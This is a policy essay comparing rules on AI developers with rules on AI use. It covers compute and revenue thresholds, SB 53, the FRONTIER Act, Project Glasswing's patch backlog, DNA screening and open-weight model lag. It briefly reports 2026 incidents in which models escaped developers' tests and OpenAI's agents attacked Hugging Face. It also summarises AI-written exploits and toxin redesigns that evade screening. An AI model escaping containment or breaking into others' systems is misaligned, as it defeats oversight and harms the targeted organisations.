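| Training computation, such as 10^26 operations | Estimated before training | The largest models, including harmless ones | Small reasoning models, distilled models and specialised models |
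| Training cost, such as $100 million | Estimated before training | Expensive models, including those of new startups | Cheap models that match older, expensive ones |
| Capability in tests | During or after training | Dangerous models of any size, if the tests work | Abilities that the tests do not reveal |
| Number of users | After release | Models on which many people depend | Unreleased models and uncounted downloads |
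| Company revenue, such as $500 million a year | After the company closes its accounts | Established companies, including some with only a minor interest in AI | Small or new companies with powerful models |

A threshold based on users suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as a fault in a widely used chatbot. It would be little help with the incidents of 2026, because the models' escapes from their developers' tests did not depend on public users.

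Capability is the closest measure of danger, and Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition based on it. But developers do most of the testing, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer whose duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. Test results also come too late for duties that should apply before training, such as protecting the model against theft.

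Bommasani and colleagues warned against basing thresholds on general measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build an influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic had few employees compared with other large businesses. A revenue or staffing threshold could also cover a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The working group thought that if lawmakers used training computation at all, it worked best as an easy first filter to identify developers that might need closer examination.

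*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a defence of the measure, similarly describes it as one tool among many, with capability tests as a supplement. A law could combine the two by requiring every developer above a computing threshold to test its models, and imposing heavier duties only on those whose models showed dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have less incentive to avoid testing, because the duty to test would not depend on the results.

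The EU's AI Act already has some of this flexibility. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The regulator can also consider other evidence, including the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model below the threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* likewise proposes thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting operations. Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds inspired these proposals, but they would still improve a model-based rule.

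Use-based rules also have a scope problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on a New York City law on automated hiring tools. Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered their software, and many showed no sign of complying.

### Opponents who prefer a revenue test

SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must meet some basic duties. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. From 2027, a state department will review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the Legislature can make them.

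In the a16z conversation, Perault and Appenzeller prefer a test based on revenue to one based on computation or training cost. A company with substantial revenue has a product in use and can afford lawyers, whereas a small team may raise $100 million and spend most of it on chips. Appenzeller says some startups in the firm's portfolio spent $100 million on training in their first year. A revenue test would benefit a16z as an investor because it would exempt many such startups.

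The firm still considers the $500 million revenue threshold imperfect, because one company reached that annual run rate after selling its product for about 15 months, with only tens of employees. But a run rate projects yearly revenue from recent sales, while SB 53 counts what a company earned in the previous calendar year. The company would also have to train a model above the computing threshold. It might eventually meet both conditions, but probably later than the firm implies.

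Other opponents of SB 53 objected that it left out small companies with powerful models. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations gave DeepSeek as an example and asked for a focus on "model risk, not developer size". The Chamber's position was consistent, since it had also criticised SB 1047 for using computing power and cost instead of capability. But no threshold can both exempt small developers, as a16z wants, and cover those with dangerous models, as the Chamber proposed.

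### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead choose which companies to regulate by how much they spend on advanced AI research, using the $1 billion threshold described earlier. This avoids several of the working group's objections to general measures of company size. The threshold would cover a developer with few employees and an enormous research budget, but not a retailer experimenting with chatbots, no matter how large the retailer was.

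Once the law covers a company, it can apply to everything the company does with AI. For OpenAI, that would include o1-mini, its larger models and models it never released. Regulators would not have to decide whether an update had created a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, that a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and report sooner if it makes a decision that could substantially increase the risk.

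They compare this to bank regulation. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. A safe financial product, however, can become risky overnight if something fails inside the bank. AI developers resemble banks here because they continually change their models and run many of them as online services.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already treat closely connected companies as one, and that such a scheme would be easy to spot among a handful of frontier developers. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue.

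Thresholds based on research spending and revenue can also cover different companies. A new laboratory that spent $2 billion on research before it had a product would be above their spending threshold and below SB 53's revenue threshold. Revenue better indicates whether a company can afford compliance out of its earnings, but spending is probably the better guide to whether it is building something new and powerful. Legislators mainly concerned with frontier risks have good reason to prefer a spending threshold, especially if the most serious accidents can happen before release.

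This proposal's main weakness is that it would miss dangerous models from developers that spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for a world in which many people can build such models. They think the largest developers would still need their own rules, because those companies would encounter new risks first. The proposal accepts much of the criticism of compute thresholds but still places the duties on developers.

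### What compliance might cost

Some compliance costs are fixed. A safety framework takes much the same work whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand, so the cost is a larger share of a small company's budget. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion.

Appenzeller describes startups of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal experience. Writing an impact report or hiring an auditor would take them away from their work, while Meta or Google could give the job to its lawyers. Ng (2024) similarly claimed in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that SB 1047 would have raised costs without improving safety, but he did not estimate those costs.

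Supporters of disclosure rules expect them to add little cost. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes, and that a duty to report accidents costs a company little until an accident happens. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. That is good evidence that Anthropic expected to be able to comply, but weaker evidence about companies without those practices. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making its competitors follow the same practices.

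None of these claims is based on measured costs. A useful estimate would count only the work a company does because of the law, excluding tests it would have run and documents it would have written anyway. The same document could add very little to Anthropic's costs but a great deal to a new company's.

The objection is strongest against a law that gives every developer the same duties. Under SB 53, a developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish fairly simple information, such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections. Appenzeller's seven researchers could probably manage the publication duties without hiring a legal department, and if their models fell below the computing threshold, the law would not cover them.

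SB 53 places more requirements on larger companies, but the penalties are modest. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. The Chamber and its allies called this excessive for a paperwork error. The maximum might be excessive for a trivial mistake, but the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

A sharp threshold can still distort decisions. Appenzeller asks what would happen if two companies that had each spent $55 million on training merged under a law with a $100 million threshold. The merged company might have duties that neither company had, even though its models had not changed. Lawmakers can soften this effect by adding duties gradually, as SB 53 does to some extent, or by giving companies time to adjust.

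Perault argues that laws on harmful use would mostly not need exemptions for small companies. This is plausible for a law against fraud, which requires nothing new of an honest company. It does not hold for use-based rules that require paperwork in advance, which is why the Texas bill discussed earlier exempted small businesses as users.

### What open-weight developers can comply with

Developers of open-weight models have a stronger objection to duties that continue after release, because they do not control other people's copies. A law that required every developer to monitor use or shut down misused copies would in effect prohibit open release.

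Before release, an open-weight developer can still meet duties to protect the weights, test the model with and without its safeguards, and publish the results.

SB 53 mostly stays within these limits. It treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so an open-weight developer has to publish the required report. The developer must also report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the duties listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis do not include monitoring other people's copies or shutting them down.

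The Chamber and its allies wanted the law to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unrelated parties have substantially modified. This exemption would be reasonable for duties after release, since the original developer may not know about the changes, but it would be too broad if it let the developer's assessment before release ignore the obvious possibility that someone would remove the safeguards.

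A general duty of reasonable care, as in SB 1047, is harder to assess. A company can meet such a duty, but fear of a jury's verdict could still discourage it from publishing, even if it would have won in court.

It is less clear whether such rules have reduced open releases. Ng wrote that open source had come closer to "a major blow" than many people realised, but SB 1047 never took effect. Appenzeller says American open-source AI has slowed partly because companies worry about being sued, while some of the best open models now come from China. When making these claims, neither man named a model that a company had withheld or delayed because of a developer rule. A company may also keep a model closed to sell access to it or to stop competitors from building on its work.

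Even if Appenzeller is right about lawsuits, his explanation is not an argument against rules on frontier models in particular. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and people can already sue developers under ordinary negligence law. Repealing SB 53 would leave the risk of those lawsuits in place. Removing that risk would require a liability shield, which has the drawbacks discussed in the previous section.

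In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this might change with later models. If it does, restricting a particular release could be justified even though it would make AI less open. The objection would then depend on how the benefits of releasing a model openly compare with the dangers, which could differ from one model to the next.

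### Objections that better drafting cannot answer

Most of these complaints apply to particular ways of writing a law. Lawmakers can add capability tests or a spending test to a compute threshold, exempt small companies from costly paperwork, and limit open-weight developers' duties to what they can do before release. None of these changes requires replacing rules for developers with rules about use.

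The first of two more fundamental objections is that the number of developers able to build dangerous models could become too large for any government to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this possibility seriously. No threshold would solve this problem, because a higher one would exclude most of the dangerous developers and a lower one would include thousands of harmless ones.

The other objection, made by Appenzeller, is that restricting American developers achieves little if criminals can download an equally capable Chinese model. How often they can depends on how quickly open models catch up with the frontier, and the answer may differ between fraud and biological weapons.

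Neither objection applies to everything a developer does. Even if anyone can download a foreign model, it is no less important for OpenAI to contain its own agents during a test, or for Anthropic to tell the companies whose systems its models have entered.

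## Relying on defences instead of limits on developers

If attackers can download a capable foreign model, limits on American developers won't keep it from them. Opponents of those limits often want to prepare the likely targets instead, for example by fixing software before criminals break into it. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics expects access to computing power to matter less than whether organisations can harden the systems they run. A good defence works whichever model the attacker uses, but it takes time and money, usually from people who had no part in building the model.

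### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a model to a disaster into five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Governments and companies can act at the first two stages by changing what AI can do or who can get it. Adaptation means acting at the later stages to reduce the expected damage from a capability that has already spread.

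The paper sorts adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a terrorist attack on a power grid, avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance through agreements between countries to prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example when the grid's operator finds and repairs flaws in its software. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, through measures such as backup power for hospitals and engineers' practice in restarting the grid.

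Prosecution, Perault's preferred tool, mostly counts as avoidance because its main value is deterrence. The a16z proposals for defensive AI count as defence. Advocates of use-based rules offer far fewer remedies, apart from compensation, although backup generators would help in a blackout whatever its cause.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for investing more in adaptation. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers. People can remove or evade safeguards, or steal the model. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, keeping virology out of a model so that it can't help terrorists also prevents it from helping medical students.

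The paper calls adaptation a "complement" to measures on capabilities rather than a substitute for them, and it recommends that developers test models before release, report the risks and release their most advanced systems in stages. The framework isn't evidence that any particular defence works, and the paper makes no claim about the merits of its examples. Governments took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and AI may produce new problems much faster.

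### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to proposing defences instead of limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning action taken before harm occurs to make the damage easier to limit. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that restrict how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models.

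They argue first that as knowledge spreads and costs fall, restrictions would have to become more and more intrusive to keep working. They also think restrictions make society more fragile. If a few companies supply every model, a flaw in one model can affect all the products built on it, much as worms once spread through the world's Windows computers. And a country that has relied on keeping a model secret has few other defences when somebody leaks it.

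*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers the history of cybersecurity as a precedent. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The transition to an internet full of automated attacks was still painful, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

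The two essays are compatible with more rules on developers than the word "resilience" might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some policies would help however AI develops, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events and whistleblower protections. SB 53 contains versions of all three. Their objection to restricting access applies to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks, but hardly to a duty to publish test results or to contain an agent during a test.

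Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that a president can restrict a company with an order, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. They call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but the costs then fall on others, including the schools, hospitals and small government offices that the essay lists as poorly defended.

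### Finding and fixing software flaws

The best recent evidence on defences comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. About 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

Repairing a flaw in open-source software takes several steps. After the model finds a possible flaw, a security firm reproduces it and judges how serious it is. Anthropic then informs the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. They write and publish a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

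AI has made the first step, finding flaws, very fast. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the newer model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as rated.

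The later steps have not kept up. Anthropic's public dashboard gives totals for open-source flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded these totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6 percent | 12 percent |
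| Remaining | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Some of the newer reports were still within the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, three-fifths of the flaws reported by then would still have been open more than five months later.

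Maintainers are the main bottleneck. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses that repair their own code can do so faster. Customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Independent specialists have questioned these figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted that few of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic later added more findings to a public ledger, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared it with the dashboard. The ledger showed 202 fixed flaws and the dashboard 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent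 as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat his comparison. If he is right about severity, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, and maintainers are spending scarce time on minor problems.

Publishing a patch creates a further danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. This used to take experts weeks. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 Firefox patches and 21 for the core of Windows. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for Firefox and eight for Windows. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, while Firefox users had waited a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in public code and the browser update that contained it.

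Windows users receive a patch when Microsoft publishes it, but many organisations install it gradually. One of the faster systems takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of an organisation's devices, and a device may not have to restart until day 11. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that IT teams often test patches first because a bad one can crash their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Attacks can come sooner than that. Digital Today reports two on other software within about 10 and 20 hours of the flaws becoming public, though it does not attribute either to AI.

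The costs favour the attacker too. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in computing fees. A criminal would also have to find targets and avoid detection, but would need only one organisation that has not installed the patch. Defenders' costs are harder to add up because so many people bear them, from the volunteer who writes the patch to the hospital that takes a system offline to install it.

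Patching works worst on equipment that is hard to update, such as medical devices and industrial controls, which may have fixed maintenance periods or depend on the manufacturer for new software. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of open release points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. The same article also gives a good example in favour of open release. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

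None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that getting better at finding flaws eventually favours defenders. Developers can catch errors before publishing software, and Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out whole classes of mistakes. But Anthropic itself says the current period, in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, carries new risks.

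### Screening orders for DNA

A terrorist who gets advice on biological weapons from an AI model still has to obtain the biological material. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA by sending the sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule. Suppliers can screen these orders. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, a specialist examines any match, and staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. If not, the supplier can refuse the order.

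Suppliers therefore have to act, and so do companies that sell benchtop machines for making DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Software can compare sequences quickly, although a match causes a delay while somebody reviews it. Getting all suppliers to screen takes much longer. The US government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* offers the screening rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a model. The order led to a framework that tied federal research funding to using suppliers that screen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials that May to revise or replace the framework.

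Suppliers pay for screening software and specialists, and honest customers sometimes wait longer for their orders. A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster, so a voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A legal duty to screen would remove that disadvantage within one country but not between countries.

A buyer can evade screening by choosing a supplier that does not screen, splitting an order among several companies, or using a benchtop machine. AI can also weaken the screening itself. In October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening programs missed them. The makers improved the programs, but some redesigned sequences still got through. The researchers did not make the toxins, so it is uncertain how many would have been harmful.

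The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA screening among measures for societal resilience and calls current resilience efforts in general "uneven and largely untested". Narayanan and Kapoor suggest finding the gaps by asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Their support for screening also fits poorly with the slogan, because screening is a control on the supplier of a general-purpose product, although this supplier can see the danger in the order itself.

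### How much time defenders have

Defenders have to finish this work before dangerous capabilities become widely available. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

Toner explains that the buffer is temporary because the cost of reproducing any given level of AI ability falls rapidly. Governments may be able to keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but to prevent anyone from getting AI that can, for example, help a novice attack a power grid, they would have to watch more and more people.

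The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of the buffer's length. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models of February 2026, and about as well in the simulation as a closed model from November 2025. Epoch AI has estimated the lag in general ability, and its *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for hacking.

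| Measurement | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch's later figure for hacking comes from a newer model on different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI's simulations had no human defenders, and the institute warned that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

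On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The tests differed from Anthropic's, so GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's model may not be equally capable. Still, less than seven months after Anthropic launched Glasswing, anyone could download a model that did a similar job. By then, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

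The buffer can be longer than the lag, because with a good forecast it starts before the first capable model exists. Toner thinks it has already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. She would lengthen it through better forecasts and limited measures that delay wide availability, such as keeping the newest models private for some months. She disagrees with trying to restrict access indefinitely, but supports some limits on developers to allow time for building defences.

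She doubts that the approach would be enough if AI advanced very quickly or several new threats arrived at once. She is also less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face was a small example of the difficulty, because some of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype and so the company had no buffer.

### What defenders need from developers

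A hospital can't repair everything at once. If developers report that new models are suddenly much better at attacking a certain kind of network equipment, its staff know what to repair first and may have time to do it before attackers have similar models. If nobody outside the developer knows, the hospital may learn of the danger only when an attacker uses such a model.

Bernardi and colleagues describe useful information from every stage of a model's development and use. Reports of large training runs suggest where new abilities may appear. Tests before release reveal some of those abilities, and a staged release shows how a limited group of people uses them. Incident reports reveal what the tests missed. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, prepared early by funding work to protect infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws.

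Incident reports are particularly valuable when the victims have noticed nothing, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents. Until someone tells them, they cannot look for stolen data or close the route the agent used, and other organisations with the same weakness cannot learn from the incident.

Some of this information would also help attackers, so developers cannot publish all of it. Software researchers manage this problem by telling the maintainer about a flaw privately and publishing after a delay. Developers could likewise give detailed results to a government institute and the likely targets first, and publish a summary for everyone else.

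Anthropic shared its findings voluntarily, and it held back Mythos Preview while its partners worked on their defences. Another company might do neither, especially if a competitor was about to release a similar model. A law can require testing and reporting, but that law would regulate developers, even if it helped defenders a great deal. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on defences and opposes every rule on model development.

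### Rules and defences in an invented case

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that misuse of AI will cause $100 billion of damage over some period. The expected cost of doing nothing is then $2 billion. Rules on developers would cost $0.3 billion over the same period and halve the chance to 1 percent. Defences would also cost $0.3 billion and halve the damage to $50 billion. Unlike in the earlier liability example, these are costs to society as a whole, whoever pays them.

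With rules alone, the total is $1.3 billion, made up of $0.3 billion for the rules and $1 billion in expected damage (1 percent of $100 billion). With defences alone, the total is the same, because the defences also cost $0.3 billion and the expected damage is again $1 billion (2 percent of $50 billion). With both, the measures cost $0.6 billion and the expected damage is $0.5 billion (1 percent of $50 billion), for a total of $1.1 billion. The table shows the totals under different assumptions, with the lowest in each row in bold.

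| Expected total, in billions of dollars | Neither | Rules only | Defences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules halve the chance, defences halve the damage | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | **1.1** |
| Defences remove only a quarter of the damage | 2.0 | **1.3** | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| Rules cut the chance only to 1.8 percent | 2.0 | 2.1 | **1.3** | 1.5 |

In the second row, patches arrive late or hospitals cannot install them. Once the rules have reduced expected damage to $1 billion, defences that remove a quarter of it save $0.25 billion and cost $0.3 billion, so they would have to remove more than 30 percent to be worth adding. Without the rules, expected damage would be $2 billion, and removing more than 15 percent would be enough.

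The third row represents Appenzeller's objection about foreign competitors. If most of the danger comes from developers outside the law's reach, rules save only $0.2 billion and cost $0.3 billion, so they are worse than doing nothing. Defences still halve the damage, because they work no matter which model an attacker uses.

The arithmetic treats rules and defences as independent, which they are not. Suppose defences remove half the damage when developers share their test results, but only a quarter when they don't. If the rules require this sharing, defences alone cost $1.8 billion and rules alone $1.3 billion, while the two together cost $1.1 billion. Rules that did little to reduce the chance of an attack could still be worthwhile for the information they gave defenders.

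The probabilities are also invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis because there are no similar past events to count. An expected value treats a small chance of an enormous loss like a certain smaller one, although a society might reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster it could not recover from. The figures leave out the value of research or open models that rules might discourage, and the protection that patches and DNA screening give against attackers who don't use AI. They also don't show who pays. A developer can pay its share of the $0.3 billion for rules from its revenue, but hospitals and volunteer maintainers would have to pay much of the bill for defences, and some of them will not be able to.

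## How the distinction entered law, and who backed rules on use

Few legislatures have chosen rules on developers over rules on use, or the reverse. The European Union put both in one law, and American states have passed laws of each kind. In Congress, the main bills use the distinction mostly to separate what the states may regulate from what the federal government should handle.

### Europe's two sets of duties

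Europe came close to adopting the use-based position. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, the broadly trained models that other companies build applications on. They argued that the risk lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology itself. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalty at first for breaking them, and to publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails.

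They got only part of this. The Act that negotiators agreed in December sorts most AI systems by use. It bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and ranking emergency patients. But it also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, however customers use those models. A developer must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Codes remained only as one way for developers to show that they comply.

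The hospital's triage tool shows why the Act needs both sets of duties. The company that makes the tool has to show that it works safely, and to do that the company needs to know the limits of the underlying model. If the law covered only uses, a small software firm would have to bargain with a much larger developer for this information.

### State laws on developers and on use

In California, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. It leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, and outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, would originally have barred some releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The three laws put transparency or audit duties on large developers.

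Colorado tried regulating uses, as many of SB 1047's opponents said they wanted. In May 2024, a few days before California's Senate passed SB 1047, Governor Jared Polis signed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that deployed these systems had to assess them for discrimination, tell people about them and let people appeal. Developers had duties too, but whether the law applied depended on how a system was used.

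The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it before it took effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the 2024 law, but no court had ruled on it.

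Colorado's experience fits Ball's observation that rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on models, though one state is not much evidence. Rules on use can also attract more opponents, because so many businesses have to comply. SB 53, by contrast, has been in force since January 2026.

Bills that regulate developers can fail too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with an added duty to publish child protection plans for popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

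### A line between state and federal power

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The distinction between models and uses offers a way to limit preemption. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so there is a case for a single set of rules on training, while states can keep regulating how hospitals and employers within their borders use models. Someone can accept this division and still want strict federal rules for developers.

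The first attempts at preemption were much broader. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, whether they covered models or uses. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws were "onerous".

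The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 came closer to the slogan. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said that states should not regulate the development of AI or penalise developers for other people's illegal use of their models. The request for a national standard concerns who makes the rules, but the limits on states would protect developers from liability under state law. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

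In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left laws on use and deployment alone, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks covering, among other things, the risks of using their models internally. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that licensed auditors with full access to a company's records and staff would have checked compliance every six months. The audit and transparency requirements would also have expired after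 three years.

Trahan's office listed some of the state laws that the draft would displace. They included the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, and part of California's law on marking AI-generated content. The marking law shows how hard it is to separate rules on use from rules on models. A watermark identifies where a picture came from after someone has made it, which sounds like a matter of use, but a developer may have to build the watermark into the model.

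State lawmakers worried about how courts would treat such cases. In June, 203 of them from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter warning that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause to attack other state laws. If a state required bias tests for hiring software, for example, a supplier that had fine-tuned its own model could argue that the tests regulated development, even though the state meant only to regulate hiring. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn existing protections into a federal ceiling.

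### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties as their revenue and spending on AI grow. All would report serious safety incidents and publish information about new models. Large developers would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The very largest, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

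The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, even an unreleased one, that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could challenge an order in court.

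Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident. The secretary would have found it harder to justify an emergency order, since the known damage was far below $1 billion.

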